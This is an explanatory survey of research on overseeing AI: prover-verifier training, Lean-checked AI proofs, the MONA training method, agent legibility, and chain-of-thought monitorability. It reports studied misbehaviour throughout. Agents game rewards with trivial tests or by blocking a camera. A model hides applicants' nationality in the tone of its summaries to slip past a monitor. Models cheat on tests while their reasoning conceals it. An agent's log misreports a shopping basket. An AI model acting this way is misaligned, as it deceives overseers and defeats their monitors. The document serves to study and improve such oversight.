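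The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost vanished. But any translator that copies the solver's answer will be about as accurate as the solver, even if its text is no easier to check. The evidence that this translator's text is easier to check is thin. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organized, but Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

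The comparison with ordinary training is also uneven. The solver could reason before the translator wrote its proof, while the ordinary prover had to write its proof straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap between 57% and 22%.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. In those cases, the theoretical game gives the faithful translator the same objective as the sneaky translator, which is to make a wrong answer convincing. Kim and Lee's practical reward reduces this incentive. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that scores above average loses reward in proportion to its score. This method requires the researchers to know which of the solver's answers are wrong.

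### When nobody has the answer key

Both methods need known answers to train the verifier and to reward the provers. Developers have such answers for school mathematics and for programs with good tests, where a computer can already check the result. They most need checkable work on problems where nobody knows the answer yet.

Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers will also do so for other kinds of problems. They could not test this because they trained on only one set of problems, with fairly standard solutions. Developers could also replace the answer key with signals such as whether several attempts agree, or how convincing an argument is. But a model can make the same mistake in every attempt, and rewarding convincing arguments without knowing which are right brings back the original problem.

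An answer key also marks a solution as correct when two mistakes cancel out, so the verifier learns to approve some bad arguments. Some judgments have almost no written justification to check. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but can't explain in a way others could verify.

### Does a small model miss what a person misses?

The training doesn't use people's judgments of the solutions, so it helps people only if what makes a solution easy for the small verifier to check also makes it easy for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that this worked as well as it did. It may have helped that both models had some initial training on mathematics written by people, and that solutions to grade-school problems leave little room for unfamiliar methods.

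The size of the verifier mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover padded its solutions with empty phrases about introducing useful concepts. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but difficult to check. Better settings might have fixed both problems. But no one knows which size of model best represents a given person, and the right size could change as provers improve.

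Models can also judge mathematics by different standards from people, even when they are good at solving it. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 answers to the same problems by language models told to write like students. Human experts had graded both sets. The table shows how often each model's grade was off by two points or more, which usually meant it had misjudged a substantial step.

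| Grader | Answers by language models | Answers by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Ambiguous marking rules don't explain these errors. When a second person graded 50 of the student answers, their grades matched the original ones exactly 82% of the time and never differed by two points.

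The researchers examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini's grading differed most from the experts'. In 26 cases it misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20 it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formats. A prover trained against a verifier that makes these mistakes could learn to leave out steps that a careful person would insist on.

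This is indirect evidence against using models as stand-ins for human evaluators. During prover-verifier training, the verifier judges text written by another model, and the model graders did better on that kind of text. The model graders also had only instructions, while Kirchner's verifiers were specially trained, and newer models may grade better. The human graders were experts with a marking scheme, and a contractor with 45 seconds might be as lenient as Gemini.

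Kirchner and colleagues compared the average accuracy of people and the verifier over the rounds. Both averages can rise even if people and the verifier miss different errors, and the prover could then keep making the errors that only people miss. A more direct test would give people and the verifier the same incorrect solutions and record which ones each accepts.

### Proofs that a computer checks before people understand them

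In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics, and people then had to work out how. This resembles Kim and Lee's division of labour, but improves on it because many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Readers can therefore know that a theorem is true before they have an explanation they can follow.

One of these theorems, the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, implies that on random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the start-up's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed Lean's check, and the system then improved the result twice.

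Four researchers who had settled a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that August read the AI's proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter exposition for experts. Scott Aaronson (2026) remarked in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the proof before he understood it, because Lean had certified it and these experts had gone through it.

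The four experts told PSI that the proof extends several lines of earlier work and combines them "in a rather magical way". In this case, the experts did the translator's job, while the AI system improved the theorem.

Other proofs were published in a much rougher state. OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Lean had certified this proof, though not all of the others. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, as finding the paper impossible to read without AI help. The paper used earlier work without explaining how it got round known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra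 model what a central part of the construction achieved, the model assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper.

An AI translator is less dangerous when a certificate exists. If Astra had explained the construction wrongly, Moshkovitz might have misunderstood why the theorem is true, but the theorem would still have been proved. Kim and Lee's readers, by contrast, would have only the translation to rely on.

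### What Lean leaves to people

Lean comes close to the perfect verifier in Theorem 1. It applies its rules exactly, so how convincing, strange or long a proof is doesn't affect whether Lean accepts it. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI proof of this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take more than 200 days.

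But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to mean "odd". Any even number is 1 plus an odd number, so the proof takes a line or two and Lean would accept it. A proof can also rest on an assumption that somebody has added as an axiom.

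People therefore have to read the final statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so Lean makes a very long check manageable. Somebody still has to do that check and confirm that the formalization exists. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an OpenAI proof on a favourite problem was correct, noting that there was "supposedly" a Lean formalization.

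The certificate covers only the code, so the accompanying paper may still describe the argument badly. It also exists only where someone can state the goal precisely. A company that asks an agent to reorganize its files without losing anything important has no formal definition of "important" for Lean to use.

People can also misread a theorem that is correctly stated and proved. After the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one kind of quantum advantage, as he and Ambainis had conjectured. The theorem doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, because that algorithm relies on a repeating pattern that random inputs lack.

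## Does it help to reward only steps that an overseer can follow?

An agent that reorganizes a company's files may take hundreds of steps, and no proof checker can confirm that it did what the company wanted. A developer can reward the result once the work is finished. Alternatively, an overseer (a person, or a model standing in for one) can rate how useful each step is likely to be when the agent proposes it.

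When developers reward results, training reinforces every step that led to a high score, even if nobody understood what the step was for. The agent can therefore learn a long strategy that works by misleading whoever scores the result. If developers instead reward each step according to an overseer's rating of it, the agent gains nothing from such a strategy, because a later benefit that the overseer can't foresee doesn't raise the rating.

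*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method built on this difference. The method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

### Two changes to the training objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a₁ in situation s₁ that maximizes

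r(s₁, a₁) + E[γ · r(s₂, a₂) + γ² · r(s₃, a₃) + …],

where r is the reward for a step, E averages over what might happen next, and γ is the discount factor. MONA first sets γ to zero, so that later rewards no longer affect the choice of a₁. It then adds the overseer's approval, r_A, which is a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent now maximizes

r(s₁, a₁) + r_A(s₁, a₁).

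With only the first change, the agent would earn nothing for groundwork, such as reading a file before editing it. With only the second change, later rewards would still reinforce earlier steps, so the agent could learn steps that win approval while also setting up a misleading result.

One of the paper's experiments shows the difference. A language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. This score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score, which depended on how many of the first model's tests it passed. Suppose the first model could write either thorough or trivial tests, all correct, and its program would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones.

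| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total that ordinary training credits to writing the tests | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Total that MONA credits to writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards trivial tests, while MONA doesn't push it either way. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove a general version of this. At each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the immediate result and the overseer's approval of that step, but not later situations or rewards. It can still benefit from misleading the overseer about the current step.

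### What the agents learned

In the programming experiment, the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Flash to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested the program only on a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

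The approval score did not measure test coverage, so nothing in MONA rewarded thorough tests. The model probably wrote varied tests because of its earlier training, and MONA did not change that tendency.

In a second experiment, the same kind of model summarized invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

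Ordinary training took the model above this limit, although the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same finances needed "careful consideration". The MONA model stayed at about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

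The monitor doesn't seem to have caused this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the nationality in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and then the camera would end the game. But it could block the camera with a box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data Farquhar's team released for agents with neural networks. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also corrected an agent that always cheated at the start, so it does more than keep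 agents from discovering the trick.

These demonstrations used environments built to make ordinary training go wrong. In another environment, where two agents bid in auctions, ordinary training did not produce the stable collusion the researchers expected, so they could not compare the methods. The grid agent also had an unusually good overseer, because its approval came from a program that had already solved the task in the intended way.

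When the researchers added random errors to this approval, the agent had to look more steps ahead to finish the task, which also made cheating more likely. Even with large errors, looking some intermediate number of steps ahead gave good results without cheating. A developer would have trouble finding that number, since it depends on how many steps the easiest cheat takes.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the reward was the first prediction minus the second. The best agent never cheated but did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly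 everything has little opportunity to cheat, so we don't yet know whether MONA works with a realistic overseer.

### Why approval can't depend on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on what happened next. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which was not trained further, and approved the summary if that copy made the right decision. The agent learned to steer the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

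This seems to conflict with the shopping experiment, where chatbots gave better advice when the judge learned the outcome first. The outcome was reliable evidence in that experiment because the chatbot could not change whether a television had 8K resolution. The chatbot could also mislead the shopper within a single conversation, which MONA isn't designed to prevent. Whether developers should show overseers the results therefore depends on whether the agent can influence how those results look. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to withhold results and deal with deception inside a single step by other means.

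The safest kind of approval proposed is based on whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. This rules out any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. The experiments with language models used the looser standard of whether a step looks useful if the agent continues the work.

An overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it. If overseers instead wait for the actual result and base their approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

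### What does it mean to understand an action?

The idea behind MONA goes back to 2014, when Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on RLHF, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it plays the move that its overseer thinks is best, even if another would win faster.

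Christiano hoped that mistakes in such a system would be fairly harmless. A careless overseer would produce a careless agent, whereas an agent given a slightly wrong goal might work hard against its users and hide the problem. Developers could start with simple agents and strengthen the overseer as the agents improved.

The ratings still have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, crossing has an expected rating of about −0.01, so the agent takes the detour.

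In a later online discussion, a commenter asked Christiano why an overseer couldn't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale they didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that never took them would lose to one that did. He also questioned what it would mean to accept only actions that we understand, since every action has some consequences that we understand and many that we don't. For example, an overseer may know exactly which data an agent sent across a network without knowing that the data will let an attacker in.

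The commenter suggested that overseers could ask themselves how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. They would sometimes miss bad consequences, but people also do that in their own decisions. Christiano answered that people who come up with a sophisticated plan usually know why it works, unless they were lucky or found it through a powerful search. Training is a search of this kind, so it may produce an action because it looks good to the overseer, whatever its real effects.

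The commenter then pointed out that people often choose an action because similar ones have worked before, without knowing why. Christiano had acknowledged that this reasoning is too useful to give up and exposes even approval-directed agents to the same risk. An overseer who accepts "it worked last time" as a reason can also approve an action that only appeared to work.

MONA doesn't require the overseer to understand every consequence of an action. Consequences that the overseer doesn't foresee don't affect approval, so training doesn't select for them, though they can still happen by accident. But training does select for actions that the overseer overrates. Suppose an overseer rates 100 equally useful actions, with random errors that have a standard deviation of one point. The highest rating will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A more thorough search will usually find an action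 that the overseer overrates even more.

### Protecting the overseer

Such errors could be much larger when a step puts the overseer in an unfamiliar situation. In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that people may share a weakness of neural networks, which often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. Human values and judgement developed under a narrow range of conditions. Even a well-meaning AI system could give people so much power, or such strange choices, that their answers became almost random. Dai concluded that designers shouldn't assume the human part of a system is safe.

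The argument rests on an analogy, but several experiments on human judgement give it some support. For example, people were less confident about blended photographs, and evaluators sometimes approved wrong answers with complete confidence. In other cases people can tell that they don't understand what they are seeing, as when viewers of a robot's very exaggerated path suspected that it was going to neither goal. An overseer who notices this can refuse to approve the step, so overseers who don't notice are the greater danger.

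One proposed defence is low-bandwidth oversight, in which the overseer sees only short, simple inputs. Researchers could then check in advance how each possible input affects the overseer's judgement. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million two-word messages. At one minute each, checking them all would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so a team could do it. But the same vocabulary allows 10³⁰ ten-word messages, which is too many for any team to check.

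Almost any real task would have to be broken into a huge number of tiny questions, with the answers combined afterwards. An overseer who sees a contract two words at a time can't use their experience of reading contracts. The pieces may also be dangerous in combination even if each one is harmless. Researchers have disagreed about whether a system with an overseer who sees only small pieces could ever compete with one whose overseer sees everything.

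### Lost plans and dangerous steps

MONA agents can do better than their overseers, because overseers can often recognize a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. Suppose that approval accurately predicts how well the overseer would do after each possible action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes immediate reward plus this approval will earn at least as much reward as the overseer would. If approval instead predicts the results of acting optimally after each action, the agent will act optimally. So the agent's performance depends on how far ahead the overseer can predict the results of its actions.

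MONA would probably never have produced AlphaGo's move 37, because experts at first took it for a mistake and an overseer who shared their view would have rated it poorly. The agent could explain its reasons, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations give it another way to win approval for a bad step. Training agents to write explanations that people can check might reduce this risk.

A single step can also be beyond the overseer's judgement. In the programming experiment, the model could have written, in a single step, a program that recognized each test and returned the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. But even a one-line command can delete a database, and a very capable agent might need extremely short steps. Shorter steps also take more of the overseer's time. Rating 500 steps at 30 seconds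 each would take more than four hours. A reward model could supply the ratings instead, but the agent could then learn to exploit its errors.

Removing the reward for long-term schemes doesn't guarantee that an agent won't pursue them. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 criticism that a model trained on short-term rewards may still learn to plan ahead. The model may also have learned this in earlier training, in which case keeping it close to its starting policy wouldn't help either.

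It is also hard to know when MONA's benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Developers who can see long-term cheating can often fix the reward directly, while those who can't see it have little evidence that they need MONA. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of the time, except perhaps where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers didn't trust their monitors. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, since both select for whatever survives. Developers could look for evidence in advance by training an agent with and without MONA on tasks with known answers and hiding those answers from the overseer. If ordinary training produced higher measured rewards but worse work, as it did in the programming experiment, they would have a reason to use MONA on similar tasks without known answers.

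## What carries over from robots to language agents?

An overseer who rates each step of a coding agent has to work out what the step is for. People who work beside robots face a similar problem, and roboticists have tried to help them by designing "legible motion", movements that reveal a robot's goal early. The formulas for legible motion rely on four assumptions that are weaker for language agents: the robot has one of a few known goals, the observer judges effort the same way the robot does, the observer watches live, and movement is hard to fake.

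### Choosing between two ways to fix a bug

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) uses a version of the theory for agents that choose separate actions, which brings it closer to software. The observer infers the objective from a single action and the situation in which the agent took it, instead of from the cost of a path.

In one set of simulations, two agents had to meet at a series of food items, but only the leader knew the order. Teams with a legible leader did at least as well as teams with an efficient one on all seven grid sizes. The follower was a program that inferred the next target by Bayes' rule, as the theory assumes, so the experiment did not test human observers.

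A coding agent sometimes has a similarly short list of options. Suppose a shop's checkout page crashes when a customer's record has no postcode. The agent can make the page accept missing postcodes, or it can repair the import script that loses them, and a reviewer initially considers the two plans equally likely. If the agent would start by reproducing the crash 60% of the time under either plan, seeing that step leaves the reviewer's estimate at 50:50. If it would start by opening the import script 20% of the time when it plans to repair the script and 2% of the time when it plans to change the page, seeing that step raises the probability that it plans to repair the script to 91%.

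Legible behaviour here means opening the script first. Predictable behaviour means doing what a reviewer who already knows the plan would expect, probably reproducing the crash, tracing it to the script, editing the script and running the tests. The two can conflict, as they do for robots, because reproducing the crash is a sensible start to either repair and so doesn't show which one the agent has chosen. This example is only an analogy with invented numbers, and the evidence that people benefit from legible behaviour comes from robots.

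The analogy also fails when the agent does something that isn't on the list, such as deleting the code that reports the crash or adding a special case for the one record that the tests use. A reviewer who is only trying to decide between the two proper repairs could mistake either change for part of one of them. Faria's observer also judges each action without remembering earlier ones. That would be a serious handicap in reviewing code, because deleting a safety check may be harmless if the agent has just moved the check elsewhere.

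### Effort, timing and faking

A programmer who edits forty files to fix one crash has done a lot of work, presumably for a reason. An agent might make the same edits in minutes, so its edits are weaker evidence of a purpose. The earlier example of a robot heading for one of two goals gives an idea of how much this matters. After one unit of straight movement, the observer gave the real goal a probability of 0.69. If the robot gave distance only a tenth as much weight, the correct probability would be 0.52, and an observer who still believed 0.69 would be overconfident.

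The assumption that someone is watching live holds for some language agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. It could help people who intervene that often if the agent's next move were obvious. But in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of twelve people who tried a web-browsing agent wanted to leave it running while they did something else. Legibility scores are higher when an agent reveals its goal early, but early disclosure does little for someone who comes back when the work is finished.

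Language agents also describe their own work, and the description can be wrong. One of those twelve people ordered a pizza and two side dishes through the agent. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. A robot arm can mislead people about where it is going, but it can't easily appear to have put down a cup it is still holding. With a language agent, the nearest equivalent to seeing the cup is checking a record that the agent doesn't write itself, such as the contents of the basket or the list of changed files.

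Language agents have a clear advantage because they can state their goal with almost no effort. The coding agent could write that it will repair the import script. If the statement is reliable, legible actions are unnecessary, but the agent could state a false goal just as easily.

### Guessing what a model can do

People also have to guess what an agent can do, because they decide which work to give it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

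For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and mostly used those. With 18,972 examples, they could predict fairly well from the text of the questions when people would change their minds, which suggests that people generalize in regular ways.

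They then calculated how well various models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but could do worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident about these models after seeing a few answers.

An example from the paper shows how a more capable model can be the worse choice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. People correctly give the first model only arithmetic, but they assume that the second can do all three, so they give it all three. Suppose there is one question of each kind, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer loses c points. The first model scores 1 and the second scores 2 − c, so the second scores lower if c is greater than 1.

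The changes in belief came from real people, but the results for each model were calculated from predicted beliefs. Participants also saw only single answers from unnamed models, whereas someone who uses a model every day has much more evidence about it.

In the robot-arm study, high expectations had a different effect. People corrected the strong robot sooner and missed fewer of its failures, probably because they could see the arm going wrong. A wrong answer in calculus may have no such visible signs.

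### Errors that supervisors miss

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked whether any tasks are so easy that the model makes no mistakes or people catch the ones it makes. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a timetable. They also estimated how difficult people would expect each question to be.

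The models made more errors on harder questions, as people would expect, but they also failed on some very easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. A user who has seen a model add fifty-digit numbers would see no reason to check its answer to "Add 3913 and 92", but the model might still get such a question wrong.

The researchers also compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, often with human feedback. Before this training, the models often gave replies that were obviously not answers. Afterwards, they were right more often, but they also gave more plausible wrong answers and didn't decline to answer more often as the questions got harder.

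In a separate study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They accepted incorrect answers at almost every difficulty level. The exceptions were easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, both of which are simple to check. People could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers to them. Their competence region therefore depended more on how easily they could check an answer than on how hard the question looked.

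The study's participants were mostly non-experts, and it did not include models that use tools or reason at length, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Its findings about people may hold for longer, and a newer experiment with coding agents found a similar problem.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but was wrong in the other two (a silent defect). The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

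People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed one. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could easily miss this difference.

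Skill helped. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent rarely fails.

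### Can people read a chain of thought?

A language model's chain of thought is the closest thing it has to a robot's visible motion. A reader can follow it to the answer, and may feel that they understand how the model got there.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested that feeling on 80 people with university degrees. They took two models' reasoning about simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the removed one. Participants saw a sentence and four earlier ones, and had to choose which of the four would change it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on the questions where they agreed most, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

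One question involved a runner who does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the earlier sentence that gave the distance. Without the "Hmm" remark, the model would have started its next thought differently.

This example also shows that someone could understand the solution perfectly and still fail the test. The model could still read the distance in the original problem, and removing the remark may have changed only the order in which it mentioned things. The result is strong evidence that people can't tell which sentences cause the next one, but weaker evidence that they would miss a plan to cheat if the model wrote it down.

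To follow a model's reasoning from its chain of thought, a reader also needs more than understandable sentences. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage. Legibility here means whether the user can follow the text, not whether an observer can infer a goal. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. A chain can score well on legibility but be irrelevant, or have full coverage but be in a language the user can't read.

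*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a test that is closer to the one for robot motion. It gives weaker models longer and longer opening portions of a chain of thought and records how often they answer correctly at each length. This is like measuring how much of a path an observer needs to see before guessing the goal. Across 84,396 chains from 12 models, those from the best open models scored relatively poorly. But the readers were all models, so we don't know whether people would find the same chains helpful.

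### What a reader could learn at best

A perfect reader can still learn only what the chain of thought contains. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out this limit. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output, and Y the property that a monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Then

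I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

Each I measures how much the chain of thought reveals about something beyond what the prompt already reveals. The left side is the total it reveals about the output. Only the first term on the right helps the monitor. If a chain describes a program's loops and variables in detail but gives no hint that the program cheats, all its information about the output is in the last term.

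The paper proves that reading the chain can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)), compared with seeing the prompt alone. If the chain carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating, the improvement is at most 20 percentage points.

Real monitors fall short of this in two ways. They may misjudge what the model will do after such reasoning, which is the same problem as having a wrong observer model for a robot. They may also predict the output correctly but fail to see that it is bad, in which case the output is outside their competence region. More informative reasoning helps with neither problem if the monitor can't use the information.

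### Training can make reasoning more or less informative

Experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about how training affects the chain of thought. In all the experiments below, the monitor was another language model.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models on tasks whose results a program could check. They tested the models mainly by adding hints to questions and asking a monitor to judge from the chain of thought whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.25. The table shows the average changes for the two models on some of the test subjects.

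| Training tasks | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best result within the first 300 steps, so luck probably inflates them a little. Training on science also made one model's reasoning less informative in some tests. The gains didn't reliably accompany better performance, and training on very hard problems produced almost no gains.

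In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward. In another, the model was told to write a working program but earned the reward only if the program passed at least one test and failed at least one. In the third, the model compared two equally good answers and earned more for preferring the one by Google's Gemini.

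The trained models did what the faulty reward favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. The monitor flagged only 18% of these cases. A model's reasoning might include a careful plan to stay within the word limit, but its answer would be up to three times too long.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments tested different influences on the models. In Xiong's tests, the influence was a hint in the prompt. Training made the models pay more attention to the prompt, which may be why they mentioned the hint more often. In Yan and Hewitt's tests, the bad influence came from past rewards, which the prompt didn't mention. The models kept discussing their prompts in both cases, but this gave the monitor useful evidence only in Xiong's tests.

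Yan and Hewitt's remedy uses this habit. They had a language model look at answers that had earned different rewards and guess what the reward favoured, then added the guess to the prompts during training. The monitor's scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and one model's reasoning now included "We need to produce buggy solution". The method doesn't require developers to know in advance how the reward is wrong.

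The monitor had access to the chain of thought but not the output. Anyone counting words would have caught the overlong answers without reading the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the reasoning gave little warning of the cheats, but it doesn't show that all of them were hard to detect.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers can also train for informative reasoning directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sample several chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt. Each chain earns a reward for making its own output more likely than the other chains do:

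log P(output | prompt, its own chain) − log (average of P(output | prompt, chain) over all the sampled chains).

Suppose there are two chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47, before an adjustment for the output's length. If the output is equally likely after both chains, the reward is zero. The formula has no term for cheating or for any particular monitor, which should make it harder for the model to learn to fool one. A χ² penalty discourages the model from giving its old reasoning a new, private meaning.

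The researchers tried this on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that truly worked | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that it wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Before this training, about 85% of all programs were cheats that the monitor missed, compared with about 17% afterwards. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed well over half of the remaining cheats.

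In another test, the researchers first trained a model to reason more briefly, which lowered its score for legibility and coverage from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. The new training then recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. The scoring criterion was whether an unaided human could understand the text, but a language model gave the scores.

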